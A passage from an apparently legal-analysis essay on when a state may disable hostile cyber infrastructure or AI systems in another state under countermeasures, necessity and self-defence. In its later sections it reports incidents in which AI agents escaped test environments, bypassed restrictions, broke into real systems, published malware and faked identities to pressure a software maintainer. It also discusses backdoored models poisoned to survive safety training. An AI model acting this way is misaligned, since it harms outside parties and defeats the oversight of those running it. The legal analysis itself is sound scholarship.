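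Schaller is more concerned about conflict between states. A government can plead necessity against a country that has done nothing wrong, which makes the plea a convenient pretext for interfering with foreign networks. He thinks such interference could escalate badly because attackers are hard to identify and events move fast. In 2017 he knew of no practice showing how states would invoke necessity in response to a cyber incident.

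One reply is that frequent attacks need not lead to frequent pleas of necessity, because few attacks gravely threaten an essential interest and leave the victim no other remedy. Arimatsu and Schmitt regard necessity as a useful way to fill gaps in the law and rely on its strict conditions to prevent abuse. They also warn that if necessity were too narrow to let other states help a technologically weak victim, the victim would have a reason to call the operation an armed attack so that its allies could join in.

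This reply depends on states applying the conditions honestly. A state that pleads necessity is the first to judge whether it meets them, just as an injured state is the first to judge whether it may take countermeasures. The risk is greater with necessity, because the state that bears the consequences may be innocent.

Lahmann proposes a treaty for cyber emergencies that would define the incidents and infrastructure it covered. His model is the 1969 convention on when a coastal state may intervene on the high seas to prevent oil pollution. States adopted it after the Torrey Canyon disaster, when they expected more tanker accidents.

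The endangered state would first have to inform the server's operator and the host state so that they could end the attack themselves. It could enter the server only if they failed to act or if extreme urgency left no time to inform them. An independent arbiter would review the incident afterwards, and a state that had hit an uninvolved system or acted disproportionately would have to pay compensation.

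Lahmann applies the idea to the attacks on Estonia in 2007. The Estonian authorities traced most of the malicious traffic to servers in Russia and asked the Russian government to stop it, but the government ignored the request. Under his treaty, Estonia could then have tried to interrupt the traffic on Russian territory without first proving that the Russian government was responsible.

Schaller also takes the 1969 convention as a starting point, but he would focus on procedures such as consultation and notification, which governments usually find less controversial than substantive rules. Even a binding agreement on procedure would be complex and slow to negotiate, so he suggests beginning with a non-binding code of conduct.

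Either approach could govern emergency shutdowns without settling what "induce" means. But Lahmann admits that a treaty might make hack-backs more common, and that these can hit the wrong target or escalate a dispute. A cyber treaty would also be harder to apply than the oil convention, because everyone can see a leaking tanker, while only B's analysts may have seen the evidence about a server. Independent review would therefore matter more, but states have so far been sceptical of creating an independent body to attribute cyberattacks.

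### Self-defence against an armed attack

A state acting in self-defence may aim to halt and repel an attack, by force if necessary. But it may do so only against an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice has equated with the gravest uses of force. In *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law*, Schmitt (2017) has no doubt that an operation causing significant physical damage or injury is grave enough. The Tallinn experts assessed operations that only disrupt by their "scale and effects", a standard Schmitt considers correct but of little practical use.

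B has a serious argument that A's operation is an armed attack if patients die because the hospitals' systems are down, but it probably isn't one if doctors can manage with paper records. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may invoke self-defence against criminals or other private attackers. As of 2021, no state had invoked self-defence in response to a hostile cyber operation, according to Arimatsu and Schmitt.

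If A's operation does qualify, B may use necessary and proportionate force against it. Lawyers disagree about whether self-defence also covers a remote shutdown that involves no force. Buchan argues in *Non-Forcible Measures and the Law of Self-Defence* (2023) that it does, partly because the right is older than the general ban on force. In 1837 British forces entered the United States and destroyed the Caroline, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The two governments then argued about whether self-defence could excuse the violation of American territory.

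Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this "inherent right" and does not restrict it to forcible measures. Buchan also cites the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO members must help an attacked ally with such action as they deem necessary, "including the use of armed force". The word "including" implies that they may also help without using force.

Most commentators see self-defence as an exception to the ban on force, so it cannot cover conduct that the ban never prohibited. Judge Rosalyn Higgins took a similar view in her 2004 separate opinion on the wall that Israel was building in occupied Palestinian territory. She was not convinced that a non-forcible measure such as a wall could be self-defence.

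Those who share her view generally treat non-forcible responses to an armed attack as countermeasures. On the strict reading, countermeasures may only induce compliance, so B could bomb the server in self-defence but could not switch it off remotely to stop the same attack. Buchan answers that the right to use force must include the right to take milder measures, and that otherwise the law may push victims to escalate.

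Buchan's argument is strong, but his evidence of state practice is more mixed. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the European Economic Community, Australia and Canada restricted trade with Argentina and justified this by their "inherent rights". The phrase fits Buchan's theory, but they did not specify in their joint statement that they meant the right of self-defence.

Buchan treats countermeasures as a way to enforce the law and self-defence as a way to protect the victim. This division is close to the strict reading, so his argument offers little support for direct-action countermeasures.

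### The three grounds compared

The grounds also differ in what B may owe afterwards. Article 27 leaves open whether a state that relies on them must compensate for the material loss it causes. Buchan quotes the commission as explaining that the possible situations are too varied for detailed rules, so the states concerned must agree on any payment. The case for compensation is strongest under necessity, because the state that suffers the loss may have done nothing wrong. In the Danube case, Hungary accepted that it would have owed its partner compensation even if its necessity plea had succeeded.

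| | Countermeasures | Necessity | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An earlier breach by the target state | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | An armed attack or, on the widely held view, an imminent one |
| Permitted aim | To induce compliance; lawyers dispute whether ending the harm is enough | To protect the interest | To halt and repel the attack |
| Attribution to a state | Required, either for the attack or for a failure to prevent it | Not required | Disputed where the attackers are private |
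| Notice | A demand to comply and, unless the case is urgent, notice and an offer to negotiate | No separate duty, but the host state must have a chance to act if it can do so in time | None beforehand, but the state must report to the UN Security Council |
| Main limits | No force; proportionate to the injury; temporary and as reversible as possible | Only means available; no serious impairment of others' essential interests; no substantial contribution to the emergency | Necessary and proportionate to repelling the attack; must stop once the Security Council has taken the necessary measures |
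| Compensation for loss | Open, though states rarely ask for it | Open, with the strongest case where the target is innocent | Open under Article 27, but hard for the attacker to claim |

Article 27 also preserves B's duty to comply with its original obligation once the excuse no longer applies. If B disabled the server out of necessity, it must therefore restore access when the danger has passed, even if A has not yet paid for the damage.

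### Serious harm below the threshold

Direct-action countermeasures still serve a purpose alongside necessity and self-defence, because a state can suffer serious harm without meeting the conditions of either. Suppose A's agency attacks the hospitals' payroll and booking systems. Doctors can still treat emergencies, but staff go unpaid and thousands of people lose their appointments. This is probably not a grave peril under Article 25, and it is far from an armed attack. Only a direct-action countermeasure would then let B disable the server to stop the attack.

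B can lack a remedy even when the harm is grave. If it could restore the hospitals quickly by replacing their whole network for $200 million, it could not plead necessity, because it would have another way to restore them. The victim would then have to spend that much to avoid disturbing the attacker's server. Neither necessity nor self-defence would help B keep the $50 million as compensation, since collecting money for past damage does not avert a peril or repel an attack.

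A strict reader can reply that the commission left this gap on purpose. It set demanding conditions for acting directly against a danger, and states could avoid those conditions if they were allowed to call the same act a countermeasure. A state that suffers lesser harm is also better able to wait for pressure to work.

But the conditions of necessity are demanding largely because a state can invoke it against an innocent state. There is less reason to require grave harm before B may stop an attack that A itself is carrying out. Under the strict reading, A also benefits from keeping each operation just below the threshold, where B can respond only with pressure.

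If the attack is grave and B can attribute it to A, B may defend the shutdown as a countermeasure and plead necessity in the alternative. To defend it as a countermeasure, at least on the mixed reading, B has to show that it was trying to change A's conduct, while to establish necessity it has to show that persuading A would have taken too long to save the patients.

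## Disabling a dangerous AI system in another state

An AI system can attack foreign networks without anyone having told it to, and its operator may be unable to stop it. Suppose such a system is running in a data centre in A, and B breaks in remotely and shuts it down. B damages no equipment and leaves the system's files intact, so that A can restart it later. The operation then respects the ban on force and is about as reversible as it can be, which every reading requires. Whether B may do this depends on what A has done wrong, and that differs between four cases:

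1. A government agency in A runs an AI system that is attacking networks in B.
2. A company in A has lost control of a system that is attacking B, and A's government refuses to act.
3. A company in A has lost control in the same way, but A's government wants to stop the system and can't.
4. A developer in A is training a powerful system that B considers dangerous, but the system has harmed no one.

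Kurosaki's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) cites Article 49 in discussing responses to attacks on AI infrastructure, but does not address what purpose a countermeasure must have. Neither does *Attacking Big Data*, a post about sabotaging China's AI development by the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen for the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point. How the three readings apply to AI systems is therefore an inference from the general rules.

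### Whether the shutdown needs an excuse

B needs an excuse only if the shutdown breaches an obligation to A, most likely the obligation to respect its sovereignty. Kurosaki groups France with the African Union, which regards any unauthorised access as a violation. Most Western governments consider whether an operation caused physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided a clear position. B's shutdown stops the system functioning, so most Western governments would probably agree with France that B had violated A's sovereignty.

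According to an article in Just Security, international law also protects AI agents that public or private bodies use for inherently governmental functions. The article counts healthcare, transport and financial services among these functions. If A's hospitals rely on the same model that is attacking B, shutting down the whole model could be a breach for that reason too.

Kurosaki himself is concerned with the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) and data poisoning (corrupting the data a system learns from). He argues that Britain and the United States call their AI infrastructure vital to national security while holding legal views that leave it unprotected. If B likewise treats its own AI data centres as strategic assets, it will find it hard to maintain that it may switch off another state's without any justification.

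### Harm that nobody ordered

In several incidents in 2026, AI systems acted against outsiders without instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), an October report on the American company's Claude models, describes some of the mildest. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that one model sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

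Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Neither the company nor the US government had ordered any of these actions. If the websites had belonged to B, B would have had grounds to complain, but the harm would hardly have been serious enough for a breach of due diligence.

Other incidents did more damage. In September, Anthropic analysed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was mistakenly connected to it. In one case, the model mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, the model published malicious software in a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

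In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the agents as acting in unexpected ways during an internal evaluation. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had attacked it but could not identify the agent's underlying model.

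A government can hardly stop an AI system when even the company running it doesn't know what the system is doing. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, OpenAI discovered that its own test was responsible about ten days after the agent escaped from its test environment. One of Anthropic's four cases dated from January, but the company found it only in August.

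OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so no state had to decide whether another state was to blame. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, repeats the security expert Bruce Schneier's question about what international crisis would have followed if the model had been Chinese. In such a case, state B might see a skilled attack coming from state A but not know whether a government agency, a company or a criminal group was behind it. B would also carry the burden of proof, and CCDCOE notes that international courts tend to require clear and convincing evidence.

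### A government agency's system

Attribution is simplest if a state's own agency runs the system. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, gives the example of a military unit whose cyber operation uses an autonomous capability and is attributable to its state even if the unit could not have foreseen the consequences. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) reaches the same result from the rule that an organ's conduct is the state's conduct, whatever executed the individual act. Autonomy makes it harder to decide which person is to blame, but that question is separate from attribution to the state.

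An incident in Britain in July 2026 came close to being an example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in ten of which agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

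According to the figures in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten runs involved one model, Mythos 5. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Under Schmitt's rule, their acts were still attributable to Britain because a British government body was running them. The acts probably did not breach international law, since AISI found no resulting harm.

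If a system like this did real damage in B, A's most likely breach would be a violation of sovereignty. Coercive intervention is harder to establish if no official meant to coerce anyone. In the Lieber Institute post, Corn and Jensen look to the intended outcome when they consider whether corrupting China's data would be coercive. By that standard, an attack nobody intended would not be coercive, however much damage it did.

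A might plead force majeure, which excuses a state when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to meet its obligation. A state cannot rely on this excuse if its own conduct caused the situation. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. An agency that had done the same would struggle to argue that the result was an outside event. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) treats foreseeability as an increasingly important test of responsibility for AI-enabled operations. As more incidents are publicised, agencies will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen another.

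If A's agency could stop the system but chooses not to, B is in the same position as in the hospital attack, and each of the three readings leads to the same conclusion as it did there.

But A may comply as soon as it learns what is happening. AISI terminated all its runs within an hour of the security alert. If A would react as quickly to a telephone call, B could not show that it needed a countermeasure to obtain compliance. Crawford treated this need as a separate requirement.

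The choice of reading matters most if the agency wants to stop its own system but no longer can. A is still in breach, because the attack is its organ's conduct, and it still owes reparation. B can withhold the $50 million to press A to pay for the damage, but this can't make A stop an attack it is unable to stop. The strict reading therefore leaves B without any countermeasure that would end the attack.

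On the mixed reading, B can shut the system down if B also seeks something A can still deliver, such as compensation or an assurance that the agency will not run the system again without better controls. On the broad reading, B doesn't need that aim. On either reading, the shutdown ends A's breach, because the attack was the breach.

If the attack is grave enough for B to plead necessity, B need not find out whether the agency has lost control or is only pretending it has.

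### A company's system in a state that refuses to act

If a company has lost control of its system, the system's attack is not normally A's conduct. The test for state direction or control is demanding. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes that in the 1986 Nicaragua case, financing, organising and equipping an armed group, selecting its targets and planning its operations did not amount to "effective control". A's subsidies or military contracts for the company would not be enough either. Even instructing the company to train a powerful model would not count as instructing it to attack B.

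The attack could still be attributed to A if A endorsed it, since Schmitt lists conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts among the grounds for attribution. A government that defended the attack and told the company to continue would probably have adopted it. Ignoring B's requests would not amount to adoption.

Otherwise A's only breach is a failure of due diligence. The Just Security article says that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow people to develop and deploy AI agents in their territory. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2023) considers due diligence obligations as a way to manage the risks of AI. For cyber operations in general, CCDCOE names twelve governments that accept a binding duty, including Germany and Japan. Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have described due diligence as a voluntary norm, although Canada has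 not ruled out a binding rule. If A also considers due diligence voluntary, B must first establish that A had a duty.

B can largely solve the problem of proving A's knowledge by sending A its evidence and asking it to act. In CCDCOE's aircraft scenario, the host state probably has the required knowledge by the time the request arrives, even if it did not know of the operation beforehand.

Whether A can stop the system depends partly on who owns the hardware. Luo (2026) asks how states could carry out due diligence through computing and cloud providers, which can identify customers, preserve records, monitor some uses and restrict access. If the company rents its processors, A might be able to stop the system by ordering the provider to cut off access. A's refusal to give such an order would be good evidence of a breach.

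Pressure also has a realistic chance of working when A can shut the system down but refuses. Pressure can stop an AI system only if the government gives in, has the power to order a shutdown, and can find someone able to carry it out. In this case A lacks only the willingness to act, which a countermeasure is supposed to change. The strict reading therefore works fairly well, unless the harm is too urgent for B to wait.

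Shutting the system down is faster, but it may not end A's own breach. CCDCOE treats the host state's inaction as a continuing wrongful act for as long as that state chooses to do nothing about the hostile operations. After B shuts the system down, A still has not given any order, and the company can restart the system from its saved files the next day.

If A's duty remains unperformed, B can answer Paddeu's objection about substitute performance by saying that it has not performed the duty in A's place. B has interfered with a machine in A while A remains in breach, as it would by blocking a government website. A strict reader can reply that B has still obtained the result A's duty was meant to secure, without A's cooperation.

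The mixed reading fits this case better than it fits the criminals' server, which was worth nothing to A's government. An advanced AI system may matter to A's economy or armed forces, which would give A a reason to want it running again. B can offer to leave the system alone once A makes the company bring it under control. On the broad reading, B does not need to make this offer.

The system's value also makes it harder to keep a shutdown proportionate. The same model may serve thousands of businesses and hospitals while a few of its agents attack B. Data centres are shared too. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports regional outages after Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. Military strikes could not be justified as countermeasures,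 but B could cause similar outages by switching off a whole site remotely.

B should therefore try to cut off the attacking agents before it interferes with the model or the data centre. It should also avoid targeting the cooling and power controls, which Help Net Security lists as possible targets of cyber operations, because overheated processors may not recover and destroying them could count as a use of force.

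If the peril is grave enough, B can plead necessity too, and A's refusal shows that the host state had its chance to act.

### A willing state that cannot stop the system

If A is doing everything it reasonably can to stop the system, B cannot, on any reading, use a countermeasure to stop it. The same is true of criminals whom A is genuinely trying to stop. Pressure would not help either, because A already wants the system to stop, and withholding the $50 million would only leave A with less money to stop it.

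If A ignored warnings while the company could still control the system, B could take countermeasures to obtain reparation for that earlier failure. Even on the broad reading, this would not let B shut down the system merely to protect itself.

A's inability may not be permanent. If A lacks only information, B can supply it. OpenAI, for example, could have reacted to the Hugging Face attack sooner if it had known which model was responsible. If A lacks technical skill, B or the company that developed the model can offer help. If A turns down workable help, it is arguably no longer doing what it feasibly can, and B could then treat it as a state that refuses to act.

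The simplest solution is for A to consent. A state cannot complain about an operation it has validly agreed to, so B would need neither a countermeasure nor a plea of necessity. A government with an uncontrolled AI system on its territory might well agree, though it may hesitate to let a foreign agency into a data centre that also holds military or commercial secrets. It could limit its consent to specific machines and a set period.

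Without A's consent, B's best ground is necessity, which does not require a breach by A. AI systems make several of its conditions harder to meet. If the system has copied itself to servers in other states, shutting it down in A may not avert the danger, and B would need a separate excuse for each other state it entered. If A's hospitals depend on the system, the shutdown could seriously impair an essential interest of A. B could also be barred from pleading necessity if it contributed substantially to the danger, for instance if one of its own agencies developed the model and let it escape.

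It is also unclear how long B could keep the system off. Necessity excuses B only while the peril lasts, but an AI system that has escaped control once may escape again. A reasonable test would be whether the operator can now monitor the system and stop it.

Some governments claim a right of self-defence against armed groups in a state that is unwilling or unable to stop them. That doctrine requires an armed attack, and it does not make a state's inability to stop a group a breach that would justify countermeasures.

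### A training run that has harmed no one

A company or agency in A may be training a system that B expects to escape control or fears A will use against B. Unless a treaty or some other rule limits such training, A has breached no obligation. Corn and Jensen reach a similar conclusion about China's AI development. They consider it extremely unlikely to be an imminent armed attack. A prohibited intervention might allow countermeasures, but they don't consider China's AI development to be one in most cases.

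The three readings therefore make no difference, since all of them require an earlier breach.

A treaty limiting the size of training runs could change this. If A and B are parties and A exceeds the limit, A has already committed a breach, even though B still only fears the harm. A can also comply, because a developer can normally stop a training run, though it may not be able to stop an escaped system. Pressure therefore has a fair chance of working. If B shut down the run itself, that would end A's breach. The shutdown would be lawful on the broad reading, and on the mixed reading if B also wanted A to return to the agreed limit. However, the treaty might set out its own responses to a breach and leave less room for countermeasures.

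A's agents might also have stolen the weights or data on which the run depends. In the view of France and the African Union, gaining access would by itself have violated B's sovereignty, and Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards that position. B could then take countermeasures to obtain reparation for the theft. It could disrupt the run to pressure A into giving up the stolen weights, or act directly by deleting them from A's machines. Deletion may achieve little because, as Kurosaki points out, nobody can recall weights once they have left the developer's control.

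Whether A is in breach also depends on the scope of due diligence. CCDCOE regards it as an obligation of conduct that does not include a duty of prevention. The Just Security article takes the wider view that states must seek to prevent or mitigate harm from AI agents. On that view, A might be in breach if it allowed a reckless run without any precautions. B could go further and rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that states should act against serious risks before the science is certain. Its case would then depend on both a disputed duty and a disputed prediction.

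Necessity is also a weak ground for stopping a training run. Under the Danube judgment, a distant peril must be certain and inevitable, and B could hardly call the peril that when researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe from AI is. Kurosaki doubts that even hidden corruption of an AI system could establish a grave and imminent peril.

B's best argument is that it may have no later chance to act, because a finished system could copy itself elsewhere. B would still have to show that serious harm would follow, not merely that it might. If B is training similar systems itself, its claim that the danger is intolerable becomes hard to believe. A could also argue that B helped create the danger by racing A to build such systems.

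The table shows whether B may shut the system down to stop it, assuming the operation is non-forcible, proportionate and as reversible as possible.

| Case | A's breach | Strict reading | Mixed reading | Broad reading | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's agency runs the attacking system | The attack | Not allowed | Allowed if B also seeks A's compliance | Allowed | Possible if the peril is grave and A will not or cannot stop it in time |
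| A company has lost control and A refuses to act | Failure of due diligence, if the duty binds A | Not allowed | Allowed if B also presses A to act | Allowed if B may end harm that A should have tried to stop | Possible if the peril is grave and pressure is too slow |
| A company has lost control and A is willing but unable to stop it | None while A makes a reasonable effort | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | The main ground, unless A consents |
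| A training run has harmed no one and breaks no rule | None | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed | Very hard to establish |
| A training run exceeds a treaty limit | The run | Not allowed | Allowed if B also seeks A's compliance | Allowed | Very hard to establish |

### Proposals to sabotage AI projects

Corn and Jensen avoid most of these difficulties by arguing that sabotage may not need an excuse. They consider ways to corrupt the data China uses to develop AI, though they say they are not advocating such sabotage. In their view, no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful as such, and a carefully designed operation could impede China's progress without amounting to force or coercive intervention. *"Attacking" Big Data* (Corn and Jensen 2023), the chapter behind their post, also reviews sovereignty, countermeasures and necessity.

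Their argument fails if France and the African Union are right that unauthorised access is enough for a breach. B would then need an excuse, and the aim Corn and Jensen describe, slowing a competitor, would not support a countermeasure. Even the broad reading requires a state to seek an end to a breach or reparation for one.

According to Kurosaki, a poisoned model can behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and the hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. If A doesn't know that B has corrupted its model, A has no reason to change its conduct. Secret poisoning would therefore fail both the strict and the mixed reading, even after a real breach by A. It is also hard to reverse and could make an already dangerous system less predictable.

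The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made a different proposal in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), who defend the paper against critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, summarise it as arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into a decisive advantage, and that states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. This arrangement is called Mutually Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

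A threat of sabotage is meant to influence the rival's decision, so it resembles pressure more closely than Corn and Jensen's proposal does. If the threat fails and the state carries out the sabotage, it stops the project directly. But if the rival has broken no rule, it has no duty of cessation or reparation that a countermeasure could induce it to perform. A state that threatens sabotage to make a rival abandon lawful research might itself be committing a coercive intervention.

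*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the proposal on strategic grounds. Better algorithms and distributed training could eventually let developers do without large data centres, so sabotage would no longer stop them. States might also protect their projects so well against cyberattacks and other sabotage that rivals could only threaten missile strikes, which could lead to nuclear escalation. A missile strike cannot be a countermeasure and would have to meet the conditions of self-defence.

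An agreed limit on training runs would give these threats a firmer legal basis. If A exceeded the limit, B could demand that A stop and could warn that B would otherwise disrupt the run, much as Article 52 requires before a countermeasure. If A had not breached such a limit or any other obligation, B would commit the first wrong if the sabotage violated A's rights. A could then take countermeasures, such as disabling one of B's AI systems until B paid for the damage.
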